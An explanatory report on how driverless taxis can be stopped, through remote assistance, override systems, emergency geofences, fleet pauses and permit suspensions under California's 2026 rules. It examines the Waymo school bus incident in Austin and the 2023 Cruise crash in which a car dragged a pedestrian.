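# Stopping Robotaxis: Remote Assistance, Emergency Geofences, Fleet Pauses and Who May Order Them

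## The ways a driverless car can be stopped

A robotaxi is a taxi without a human driver. Passengers hail it by phone, and its hardware and software steer, brake and monitor the road for the whole trip. In an ordinary taxi, the driver stops when a police officer raises a hand and goes when the officer waves the car on. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, but its software can stop it, and so can the operating company's staff, who may work hundreds of miles away. Public officials have their own powers, some over a single car and some over every car the company has in the state.

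Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest American fleet. It filed two safety recalls in November 2026 that cover 4,488 cars, apparently all it has (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The 2026 target looks distant given the recall count. Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Roughly half the fleet therefore drives in California.

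Chinese companies run fleets of roughly similar size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide on September 30, 2026, and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to quarterly results reported in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (刘, 2026). Apollo Go, the service of the search company Baidu, covered 30 cities by October (虎嗅网, *小马智行*, 2026).

### The driving system and its limits

Most of the terms for stopping a driverless car come from *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, one half of the regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. Its definitions also apply to cars in commercial service. In this report, "operator" means the company that runs a fleet. The term in the regulations is "manufacturer", even for a company that only fitted its technology to another firm's car.

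An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do all the real-time work of driving for a sustained period: steering, accelerating, braking, and noticing and responding to other road users. That work doesn't include choosing a destination or scheduling a trip. The DMV can therefore treat two kinds of remote worker differently. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the system.

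The operational design domain is the set of districts, road types, hours and weather conditions in which the operator has designed the system to drive. An operator can shrink it with a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) recorded one such change in a letter about a recall of Waymo cars, whose software could let them slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a proper remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and every affected car had the change by April 20, 2026. Waymo doesn't have to reach thousands of separate owners, as a conventional carmaker does, because it owns all the cars concerned, as it stated about a different defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

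A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi must be able to reach that state without human help. This ability is part of levels 4 and 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and an operator must certify that its system meets one of those levels before testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

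A driverless car needs a working driving system to stop safely. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes an October 2021 accident in which software in a Pony.ai test car mistook a trivial rounding discrepancy for a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut down, leaving nothing to steer the car to the kerb, and within 2.5 seconds it hit a street sign. The DMV therefore also asks each operator for a second plan, describing how the car will come to a controlled stop if a system failure prevents it from reaching a minimal risk condition.

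A car that has parked itself at the kerb is in a minimal risk condition and isn't blocking traffic. If it has stopped in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it away, the DMV classes the stop as an immobilization, which the operator must report. The same stop can meet both definitions, because the definition of a minimal risk condition covers the risk of a crash but not whether an ambulance can get past.

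### From one car to a whole fleet

From the narrowest to the widest, the ways of stopping are these:

- The car stops itself, because its software has detected a red light, an officer's signal, a fault or the edge of its design domain; this takes seconds.
- A remote worker tells the car to stop where it is or to pull over, which takes seconds once the worker is looking at that car and minutes if someone has to call first.
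- A police officer or firefighter uses the override system, equipment in some cars that lets a person on the scene immobilize the car or move it; allow a minute or more, plus the time to reach the car.
- An emergency official sets an emergency geofence, an area that the operator's cars must leave or avoid for a stated time; the operator has two minutes to instruct its fleet, and the cars then need time to drive out.
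- The operator pauses its fleet, suspending all service or one kind of service, such as freeway trips, in a matter of hours or days, most of which go on deciding.
- A regulator restricts or suspends the operator's permit, at once if it finds an imminent hazard to the public and otherwise over weeks.

A police officer's raised hand stops a driverless car only if the car's software reads the signal correctly. Rivers reported that one of Waymo's two November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the software misreads the signal, the officer can only turn to the remote staff or the override.

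The official time limits cover how quickly an operator responds, not how quickly its cars move. Since July 1, 2026, operators in California have had to staff an emergency line and answer within 30 seconds. That is a large improvement on December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. But the 30-second limit ends when someone answers the call. The two-minute limit for a geofence likewise ends when the operator sends its instruction, and the last car may leave the area much later.

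The widest stops take longer to decide on than to carry out. Between October 1 and November 6, 2026, Waymo recorded eight incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and on November 9 it recorded three more, none of them with a collision or an injury. The DMV then found an imminent hazard and barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order took effect immediately, but it came after nearly six weeks of incidents. By November 17 Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five of its 13 operating areas where it had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order could apply only to the first two, so the pause in the other three depended on Waymo's own decision. The federal recalls came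 last, days after the California ban, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

### Four questions to ask of any stop

It helps to ask the same things of every stop, whether it holds one car for a minute or a fleet for a year:

1. Who may order it?
2. Who can carry it out?
3. How many cars does it reach?
4. Who may lift it?

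When an officer stops an ordinary taxi, the officer orders the stop, the driver carries it out, it affects one car, and the officer lifts it. With a robotaxi, different parties can order the stop, carry it out and lift it, and it can affect more than one car.

In an invented case, a warehouse is burning at midnight and an empty robotaxi has stopped in the lane beside it, with a fire hose across the road in front of the car. The fire captain wants the car to stay put, because if it rolls forward it will cut off the water. The captain can order this but has no way to hold the car, so the captain uses its intercom to reach a remote assistant at the operator, who can. Meanwhile other robotaxis keep turning into the street, so a dispatcher at the city's emergency centre sends the operator a geofence covering six blocks. The boundary the dispatcher drew determines how many cars have to stay away.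 At three in the morning the fire crew leaves the street to a police sergeant, who lets the car go.

The captain gave the order, the assistant carried it out, the dispatcher decided how far it applied and the sergeant lifted it. Any of them can do their own part properly and the stop can still go wrong. If the captain forgets to tell the sergeant that the car is waiting for permission, the car may block the lane until morning, even though nobody wants it there any more.

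Under California's rules, the answers for each way of stopping look like this:

| Way of stopping | Who may order it | Who carries it out | Cars it reaches | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops itself | Nobody; the software reacts | The software | One, unless many cars meet the same trouble | The software, remote staff or whoever fetches the car |
| Remote stop | Remote staff, or an official who contacts them | Remote staff, through the software | One | Remote staff, but in a traffic stop only at an officer's direction |
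| Override | Police or firefighters on the scene | The same people | One | The same people, who may also move the car |
| Emergency geofence | A dispatcher, police officer, firefighter or medic | The operator | All the operator's cars in the area or heading for it | The official, who sets the duration and may extend it |
| Fleet pause | The operator | The operator | Some or all, in any state | The operator |
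| Permit restriction or suspension | The DMV | The operator | Up to all the operator's cars in California | The DMV, after the operator has shown how it dealt with the problem |

Only the operator can carry out a stop that affects more than one car. Neither the dispatcher nor the DMV can stop the cars directly, so both send an instruction to the company and rely on it to pass the instruction to its cars. The instruction is backed by the threat of a penalty. If cars enter a geofenced area anyway, the department may restrict or suspend the operator's permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A penalty may make the operator more careful next time, but it doesn't help a fire crew while a robotaxi is in its way.

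### Who does what in California

The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning regular service to the public. According to the California State Assembly, thirty-six companies held a permit to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had received one to test without a driver. Before the regulations of April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce the size of a fleet or limit where, when and in what weather the cars drive.

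To carry paying passengers, a company needs a second permission, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC and the DMV can make conflicting decisions. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and got stuck at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV then got the company to agree to halve its fleet.

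NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, sets safety standards, collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. These powers let it influence the design of cars and their software in every state, but it does not license robotaxi services.

A city has much less formal power over the fleet as a whole. An operator that wants to test driverless cars must give local authorities written notice of the roads, the hours and the number of cars, but it does not need their consent. In January 2023, when San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted to keep Waymo from offering commercial service across the city, it had to ask the CPUC in writing. In an emergency, however, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, lets the city's own dispatchers, police and firefighters issue geofences.

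Police officers and firefighters can also direct a single car through the operator's remote staff, or use the override if the car has one. Only the police can act on a traffic violation afterwards. Because there is no driver to ticket, an officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law issues a notice of noncompliance to the operator. The operator must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, and the officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the operator to forward it.

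## Remote assistance and whether it amounts to control

Police officers and firefighters who want to stop or move a single robotaxi mostly have to work through the operator's remote staff, so it matters what the staff can make the car do. Waymo calls their role "advice, not control". Critics reply that remote staff do part of the driving, because their answer to a car's question can send it past a stopped school bus.

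### The line between advising and driving

California's DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who advise the car, from remote drivers, who work its controls. This distinction follows J3016, the SAE International standard that also sets out the levels of automation. An assistant may also alert the car that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The DMV's regulations define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the real-time driving.

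The words "part or all" make the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance less clear. The DMV's list of real-time driving tasks includes steering, braking, and recognising and classifying objects on the road. Someone who tells a car whether the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus has classified an object. Read literally, the regulations make that person a remote driver for doing part of the driving and a remote assistant for supplying information. The DMV evidently means the person to count as an assistant, since its examples of remote driving all concern the car's motion, but much of the argument about control is still about this overlap.

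### How a request for help works

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Markey (2026) wrote to Waymo on February 3 that companies had published little about their remote staff, and sent letters to six others as well. The file of replies opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), on behalf of a company that runs driverless trucks, and includes a ten-page letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations. With that letter and Waymo's *Fleet response*, a blog post from 2024, one can follow a request from start to finish:

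1. The driving system meets a scene it cannot interpret with confidence, such as traffic cones that might be closing either of two lanes, and sends a request. It may also send one when it could safely go on alone.
2. Waymo's software passes the request to a free agent whom the company has certified for that kind of question.
3. The agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the system has detected, and can rewind the pictures.
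4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path for it to follow.
5. The driving system checks the answer against what its sensors detect, and then follows it, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back into a pool to wait for a request from some other car.

The questions Waymo's remote assistants answer are often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. They can be as routine as whether a passenger has left the back seat dirty.

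The system keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent's reply, and in most cases it resolves the question before the reply arrives. It can also delay acting on a reply. McNamara pointed to a video in which an agent proposed a route and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. If the car still can't proceed, it may stop, and Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to collect it.

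Nobody at Waymo watches the cars continuously. An agent looks at a car only after it has sent a request or someone has reported a problem, which limits what remote staff can do as a safeguard. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, asks what happens if the software fails to seek help when it should. In that case, the agent may not know a car needs to be stopped until a passenger, a police officer or a dispatcher gets through.

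Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced agents, handles the more serious cases. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues non-binding recommendations, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

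The team also has a tool for a car stuck in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. An agent who uses it decides that a stopped car will move, which is hard to describe as supplying information.

### Seventy agents and a missing number

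On February 17, 2026, the day of McNamara's letter, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents, including the whole Event Response Team, work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown by roughly half.

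These figures don't include how often the agents step in. Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for that number, and all of them refused to provide it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His other 13 questions covered topics such as where the staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals take to reach them and how the companies protect the connection from hackers.

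Waymo's stated reason was that competitors could use the figure to judge its engineering progress. It also argued that a raw count of requests reveals little, because the software resolves most of them unaided. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that companies count differently and that comparisons could mislead. Motional, another robotaxi developer, did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

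I think Waymo's objection to raw counts is partly right, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey asked for, the proportion of sessions that end with a human changing the car's plan. That figure would largely settle whether the agents mostly confirm what the software was about to do.

Waymo's published mileage and staffing figures don't rule out remote help every few miles. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or some 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. If each request took a full minute and the agents never paused, they could answer one request for every six miles driven. The actual rate may be far lower.

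In November 2023, shortly after Cruise's driverless service ended, The New York Times reported that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. The two companies' staffing ratios don't show that Waymo needs less help than Cruise did, because Cruise's 1.5 workers per car included operations staff who didn't give remote help, while Waymo's 70 includes only the people on duty at one moment.

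### How far a car travels while it waits

Latency is the time a signal takes to pass between the car and the remote worker. Markey's office treated it as a major risk, and the companies' averages ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 11 feet at 25 mph and about 29 feet at 65 mph.

| One-way delay | Where it applies | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
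|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | May Mobility, low end of its usual range | 4 feet | 10 feet |
| 150 ms | Waymo's US centres, median | 6 feet | 14 feet |
| 250 ms | Waymo's centres abroad, median | 9 feet | 24 feet |
| 300 ms | Motional, from car to agent | 11 feet | 29 feet |
| 500 ms | May Mobility, worst case | 18 feet | 48 feet |

Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures. His office noted that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from abroad than from its American centres. That is correct, but it makes the difference sound larger than it is. Pictures have to reach the agent and an answer has to come back, so moving an agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save about 200 milliseconds per round trip. In that time a car travels 7 feet at 25 mph and 19 feet at 65 mph.

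The agent's own thinking takes much longer. Waymo says the average wait for an answer, including transmission and review, is "a matter of seconds". If the wait is five seconds, a car travels 183 feet at 25 mph or 477 feet at 65 mph, and the scene may change in that time. No agent could steer around a pedestrian with that delay, and Waymo doesn't ask its agents to. The delay is tolerable only if the car can drive or wait safely until the answer arrives.

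A remote driver has no such margin for delay, because the car follows the driver's control inputs directly. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and added that nobody has established a comparable threshold for remote assistance. California has not set one either. Its rules require an operator to report average and maximum latency in its safety case (the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe) and to describe how it tested the cars' ability to cope with the delay.

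Tesla was the only one of the seven to report that its staff may drive a car remotely. A worker can take over only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla described this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. The speed limit reduces the risk considerably, because a car at 10 mph travels only a little over 4 feet during a 300-millisecond delay. According to *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026), Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote drivers in China.

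### Three premises and a conclusion

The companies argue, roughly, that a remote worker isn't driving and that the car's safety doesn't depend on the worker. They say that the driving system does all the real-time driving, and that the worker gives it only information or suggestions, which it can reject and will reject if they are unsafe.

The evidence mostly supports the companies on steering and braking. Of the seven, only Tesla described a system in which a distant person works the controls. Aurora requires that its trucks remain safe if no one answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo had the German certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the agents' work was assistance or remote driving, and found that the programme followed the industry's own best practice for remote assistance.

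Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, defends the arrangement as good engineering because a system that detects when it needs human help is better than one that freezes, and much better than one that proceeds despite the uncertainty. Taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers about unclear situations, and this doesn't mean they can't drive. However, Miller thinks sending the work abroad makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

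Koopman agrees that asking for help is not a sign of failure. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) predicts that companies will not remove humans from the driving entirely this decade, and probably not in the next. The dispute is over what to call those humans and who is responsible for their mistakes. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that a worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has completed part of the driving task. Waymo had told the Senate that such information was "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and the person pressing it is certainly driving.

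Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car may drop to level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise it all the time. I don't think this fits, because Waymo's agent sees one scene for a few seconds, at the software's request, and supervises nothing before or after. The pedal comparison is also weaker than it sounds, since the software can reject a proposed path far more freely than an ordinary car can override its accelerator. But Koopman is right about the traffic light. If the car goes because a person reported a green light, that person did some of the looking that a driver would do.

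Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, draws on military aviation in *What self-driving companies should learn from drone remote operations* (2026), which Koopman recommends in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* Aviation offers an awkward precedent for robotaxi companies, because the US Air Force treats the person in charge of a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, as a pilot who is responsible for the flight, even though the crew direct it with a mouse and keyboard while its computers move the control surfaces.

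### The school bus in Austin

The assumption that the car will reject unsafe advice proved wrong on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signaling this way and stay stopped.

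An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car set off again, passing the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and none of the vehicles crashed.

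Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. I doubt either explains what happened. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. The car was standing still, and the bus's stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same scene. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

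The failure also shows the limits of the car's ability to reject an agent's input. When an agent proposes a path, the system can compare it with what the cameras, lidar and radar detect, and wait if a cyclist is in the way. When the system requests help identifying something, its own reading of the scene is uncertain, so it has much less to check the answer against. Agents therefore have the most influence on the questions the software handles worst, and a wrong answer there can pass every check the software can apply.

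Waymo's school bus problem cannot be blamed on remote staff alone. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over a software defect that could make them drive past a bus after slowing or stopping. The company had said that every affected car received the new software in November, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) put the number of cars under review at 2,895. The car on East Oltorf Street might therefore have passed the bus without any answer from Michigan. Still, a human reply was the last check before an illegal manoeuvre, and the car did not reject that reply.

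The district had already asked Waymo to suspend driving at the times when children board and leave buses. On November 24, 2025, NHTSA wrote to the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had refused the district's request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

The claim that Waymo's agents give "advice, not control" is about half true. They don't control how a car moves through traffic, but they sometimes determine whether it moves at all, which is what matters for a child stepping off a bus.

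### What California requires of remote staff

California's 2026 rules put more emphasis on the remote worker's power to stop the car than the companies' letters do. Under the DMV's testing regulations, every remote assistant must be able to immobilize the car. The assistant must also be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with the driving system performing no functions. Such an instruction has to be binding, because the assistant would lack the required ability if the driving system could reject it. Remote assistants must also follow instructions from first responders, and during a traffic stop they may not move the car until a police officer directs them to.

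In other respects the rules are much lighter for assistants than for remote drivers:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal permit from the DMV | Yes | No, but the operator must keep a record of each person's licence and certifications |
| Driver's licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No set standard |
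| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The operator must describe how it will limit the risk | No equivalent provision |
| Ability to immobilize the car | Yes | Yes |

The label matters because if the DMV decided that classifying a school bus was part of the driving task, Waymo would need a personal permit for each agent who did it in California, and the agents would have to meet the stricter standard on driving records. Waymo already exceeds the minimum in some respects, though only through company policies that it can change. It requires five years with a clean driving record, gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45% of its agents every three months, and retrains all of them every six months.

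The California State Assembly pointed out that a California taxi driver may not drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. No such rule covers a person who drives a robotaxi remotely.

The most heated dispute is over the requirement of a "valid" licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences. The company trains them on American road rules and requires upper-intermediate English. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly's staff that a foreign licence counts. Markey's office regards this as an unprecedented risk, because traffic laws differ between countries and a foreign test doesn't cover the American ones. Of the seven companies, only Waymo employs remote staff abroad. Motional has a few agents without an American licence, only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

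The objection has support in both parties. Carter, a Republican congressman from Georgia, asked the Transportation Department on February 16 to investigate the use of foreign remote staff (Carter 2026). Markey's office said that workers abroad may fall under foreign law instead of American data protection and cybersecurity rules.

I think the argument about accountability is stronger than the one about licences. A licence is a rough test of whether someone knows what a stop arm means, and an operator could test that directly for the state where the car is driving. The operator would find it harder to make up for the distance between an American investigator and a contractor's employee in the Philippines. Waymo leaves crashes and police contact to its American team, which deals with part of this problem but doesn't cover routine questions. The question in Austin seemed routine before the car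 drove on.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how quickly signals must reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The reporting would be the most useful part. With error rates for each centre, regulators could check whether agents in the Philippines give more wrong answers than agents in Michigan, which only Waymo can do now.

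## When stopping is safe and when it is not

Stopping is the standard fallback when an automated driving system runs into trouble, because a stationary car cannot drive into anyone. The resulting state is usually called a minimal risk condition, but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a car enters this state after a system failure or when it leaves its design domain. The definition doesn't address a car that has just hit someone who may be lying underneath it.

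A car in trouble has roughly four options, and each trades one harm for another:

| Response | Harm it avoids | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Driving on with a fault, or into something the software can't identify | Rear-end collisions; a blocked bus, tram or fire engine |
| Pull over | Blocking traffic | Hitting or dragging a person whom the sensors have missed |
| Stay put after a crash | Further injury to anyone touching the car or under it | A blocked lane, and perhaps a second crash |
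| Clear the road | Delay to emergency crews and public transport | Driving over a fire hose or through a crowd of rescuers |

A robotaxi that stops can be hit from behind, but the risk is hard to measure. The California State Assembly cites a paper in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. That figure doesn't separate fallback stops from ordinary braking in traffic. NHTSA investigated Cruise for braking too hard and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

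For faults, Cruise's software chose among these options using a scale of five increasingly severe degraded states. At the third level, the car could still pull over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit and which side of the car had taken the impact, using a separate set of rules that failed in October 2023.

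### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

On the night of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise's dealings with regulators after the crash ended in the suspension of its permit. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review those dealings and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. It filed both reports with the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

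The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side. The woman had entered it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

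| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and a swerve to the right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
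| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control cuts in because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the system into a degraded state, and it begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet from its first stop |

The system had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it lost her intermittently after the Nissan struck her. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by braking at the moment she landed, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also said the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first crash. That seems inconsistent with its own figures, since the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the car could have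 braked in time. Koopman argues that a pedestrian struck in the next lane should have been reason enough to slow down.

The car was right to stop at first, but that stop lasted only a twentieth of a second. The software inferred where a collision had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman lay so low and close that the car's body hid her from the lidar, apart from one raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so the car began an "outermost lane stop", Cruise's term for pulling over out of traffic. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

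Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this choice, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. The software in effect classified the collision as a glancing blow to a person, and the car still drove off.

The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the system searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was even though the system had misread the collision. The woman's feet and lower legs remained in view of a side camera throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

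The wheel mismatch ended the dragging. According to the reports Cruise filed, Kyle Vogt told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over. Exponent's comparison with a human driver was less favorable to the car here than for the initial impact, since an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and found out what it was before driving on.

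### Whether a remote worker could have stopped it

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One operator saw the woman on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. These accounts come second-hand from a Cruise employee's interview notes, and neither operator spoke to Quinn Emanuel.

An operator who connected at the fifth second had 0.8 seconds before the car began to stop on its own. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard right in front of them within 1.5 seconds, according to Exponent's report, and the operators' pictures were slightly delayed. An operator who connected earlier would still have found the car moving. A fast stop command might have shortened the dragging, but the operators in Arizona could not have prevented it.

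A remote worker can help only if the car waits. Koopman recommends that after detecting a collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) repeats the argument and adds that a safety driver could also have avoided the dragging. Waiting blocks the lane for perhaps a minute longer.

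But waiting helps only if the person who ends the wait correctly judges whether the car can move safely. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor, based on information from the same remote centre whose staff had apparently seen the woman hit the hood. A hurried operator might well have approved the pullover. The safer rule is for the car to stay put until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath, so it doesn't move if the answer is missing or doubtful.

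Emergency crews were on the scene eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman.

### The recall

Cruise recalled the driverless software on 950 cars in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed on November 7. The company described a fault in collision detection. After a car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, the fault could make it pull over when it should stay still. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault might recur.

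Cruise updated its collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The company installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service, but that service never restarted. The update was meant to make the software choose correctly between staying and moving. Koopman's proposal goes further, because it would prevent the software from making that choice just after a crash, when its perception of the surroundings is least reliable.

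San Francisco had been complaining for more than a year about robotaxis that stopped in the street and stayed there, and Koopman suspects that this is why Cruise made its cars so quick to leave the lane.

### What San Francisco counted

In late May 2022, managers at San Francisco's emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), an objection to Cruise's planned expansion, reports 92 separate incidents by the end of that year. The count covers unplanned stops in travel lanes, whether the car later drove off or someone had to fetch it, but excludes cars parked at the kerb or stuck on private property.

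The stops lasted from minutes to hours, and most involved Cruise cars. In 15% of them, several Cruise cars were stopped together. About 88% of the stops were on streets with public transport, and 70% were on the 12% of streets where more than two-thirds of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen.

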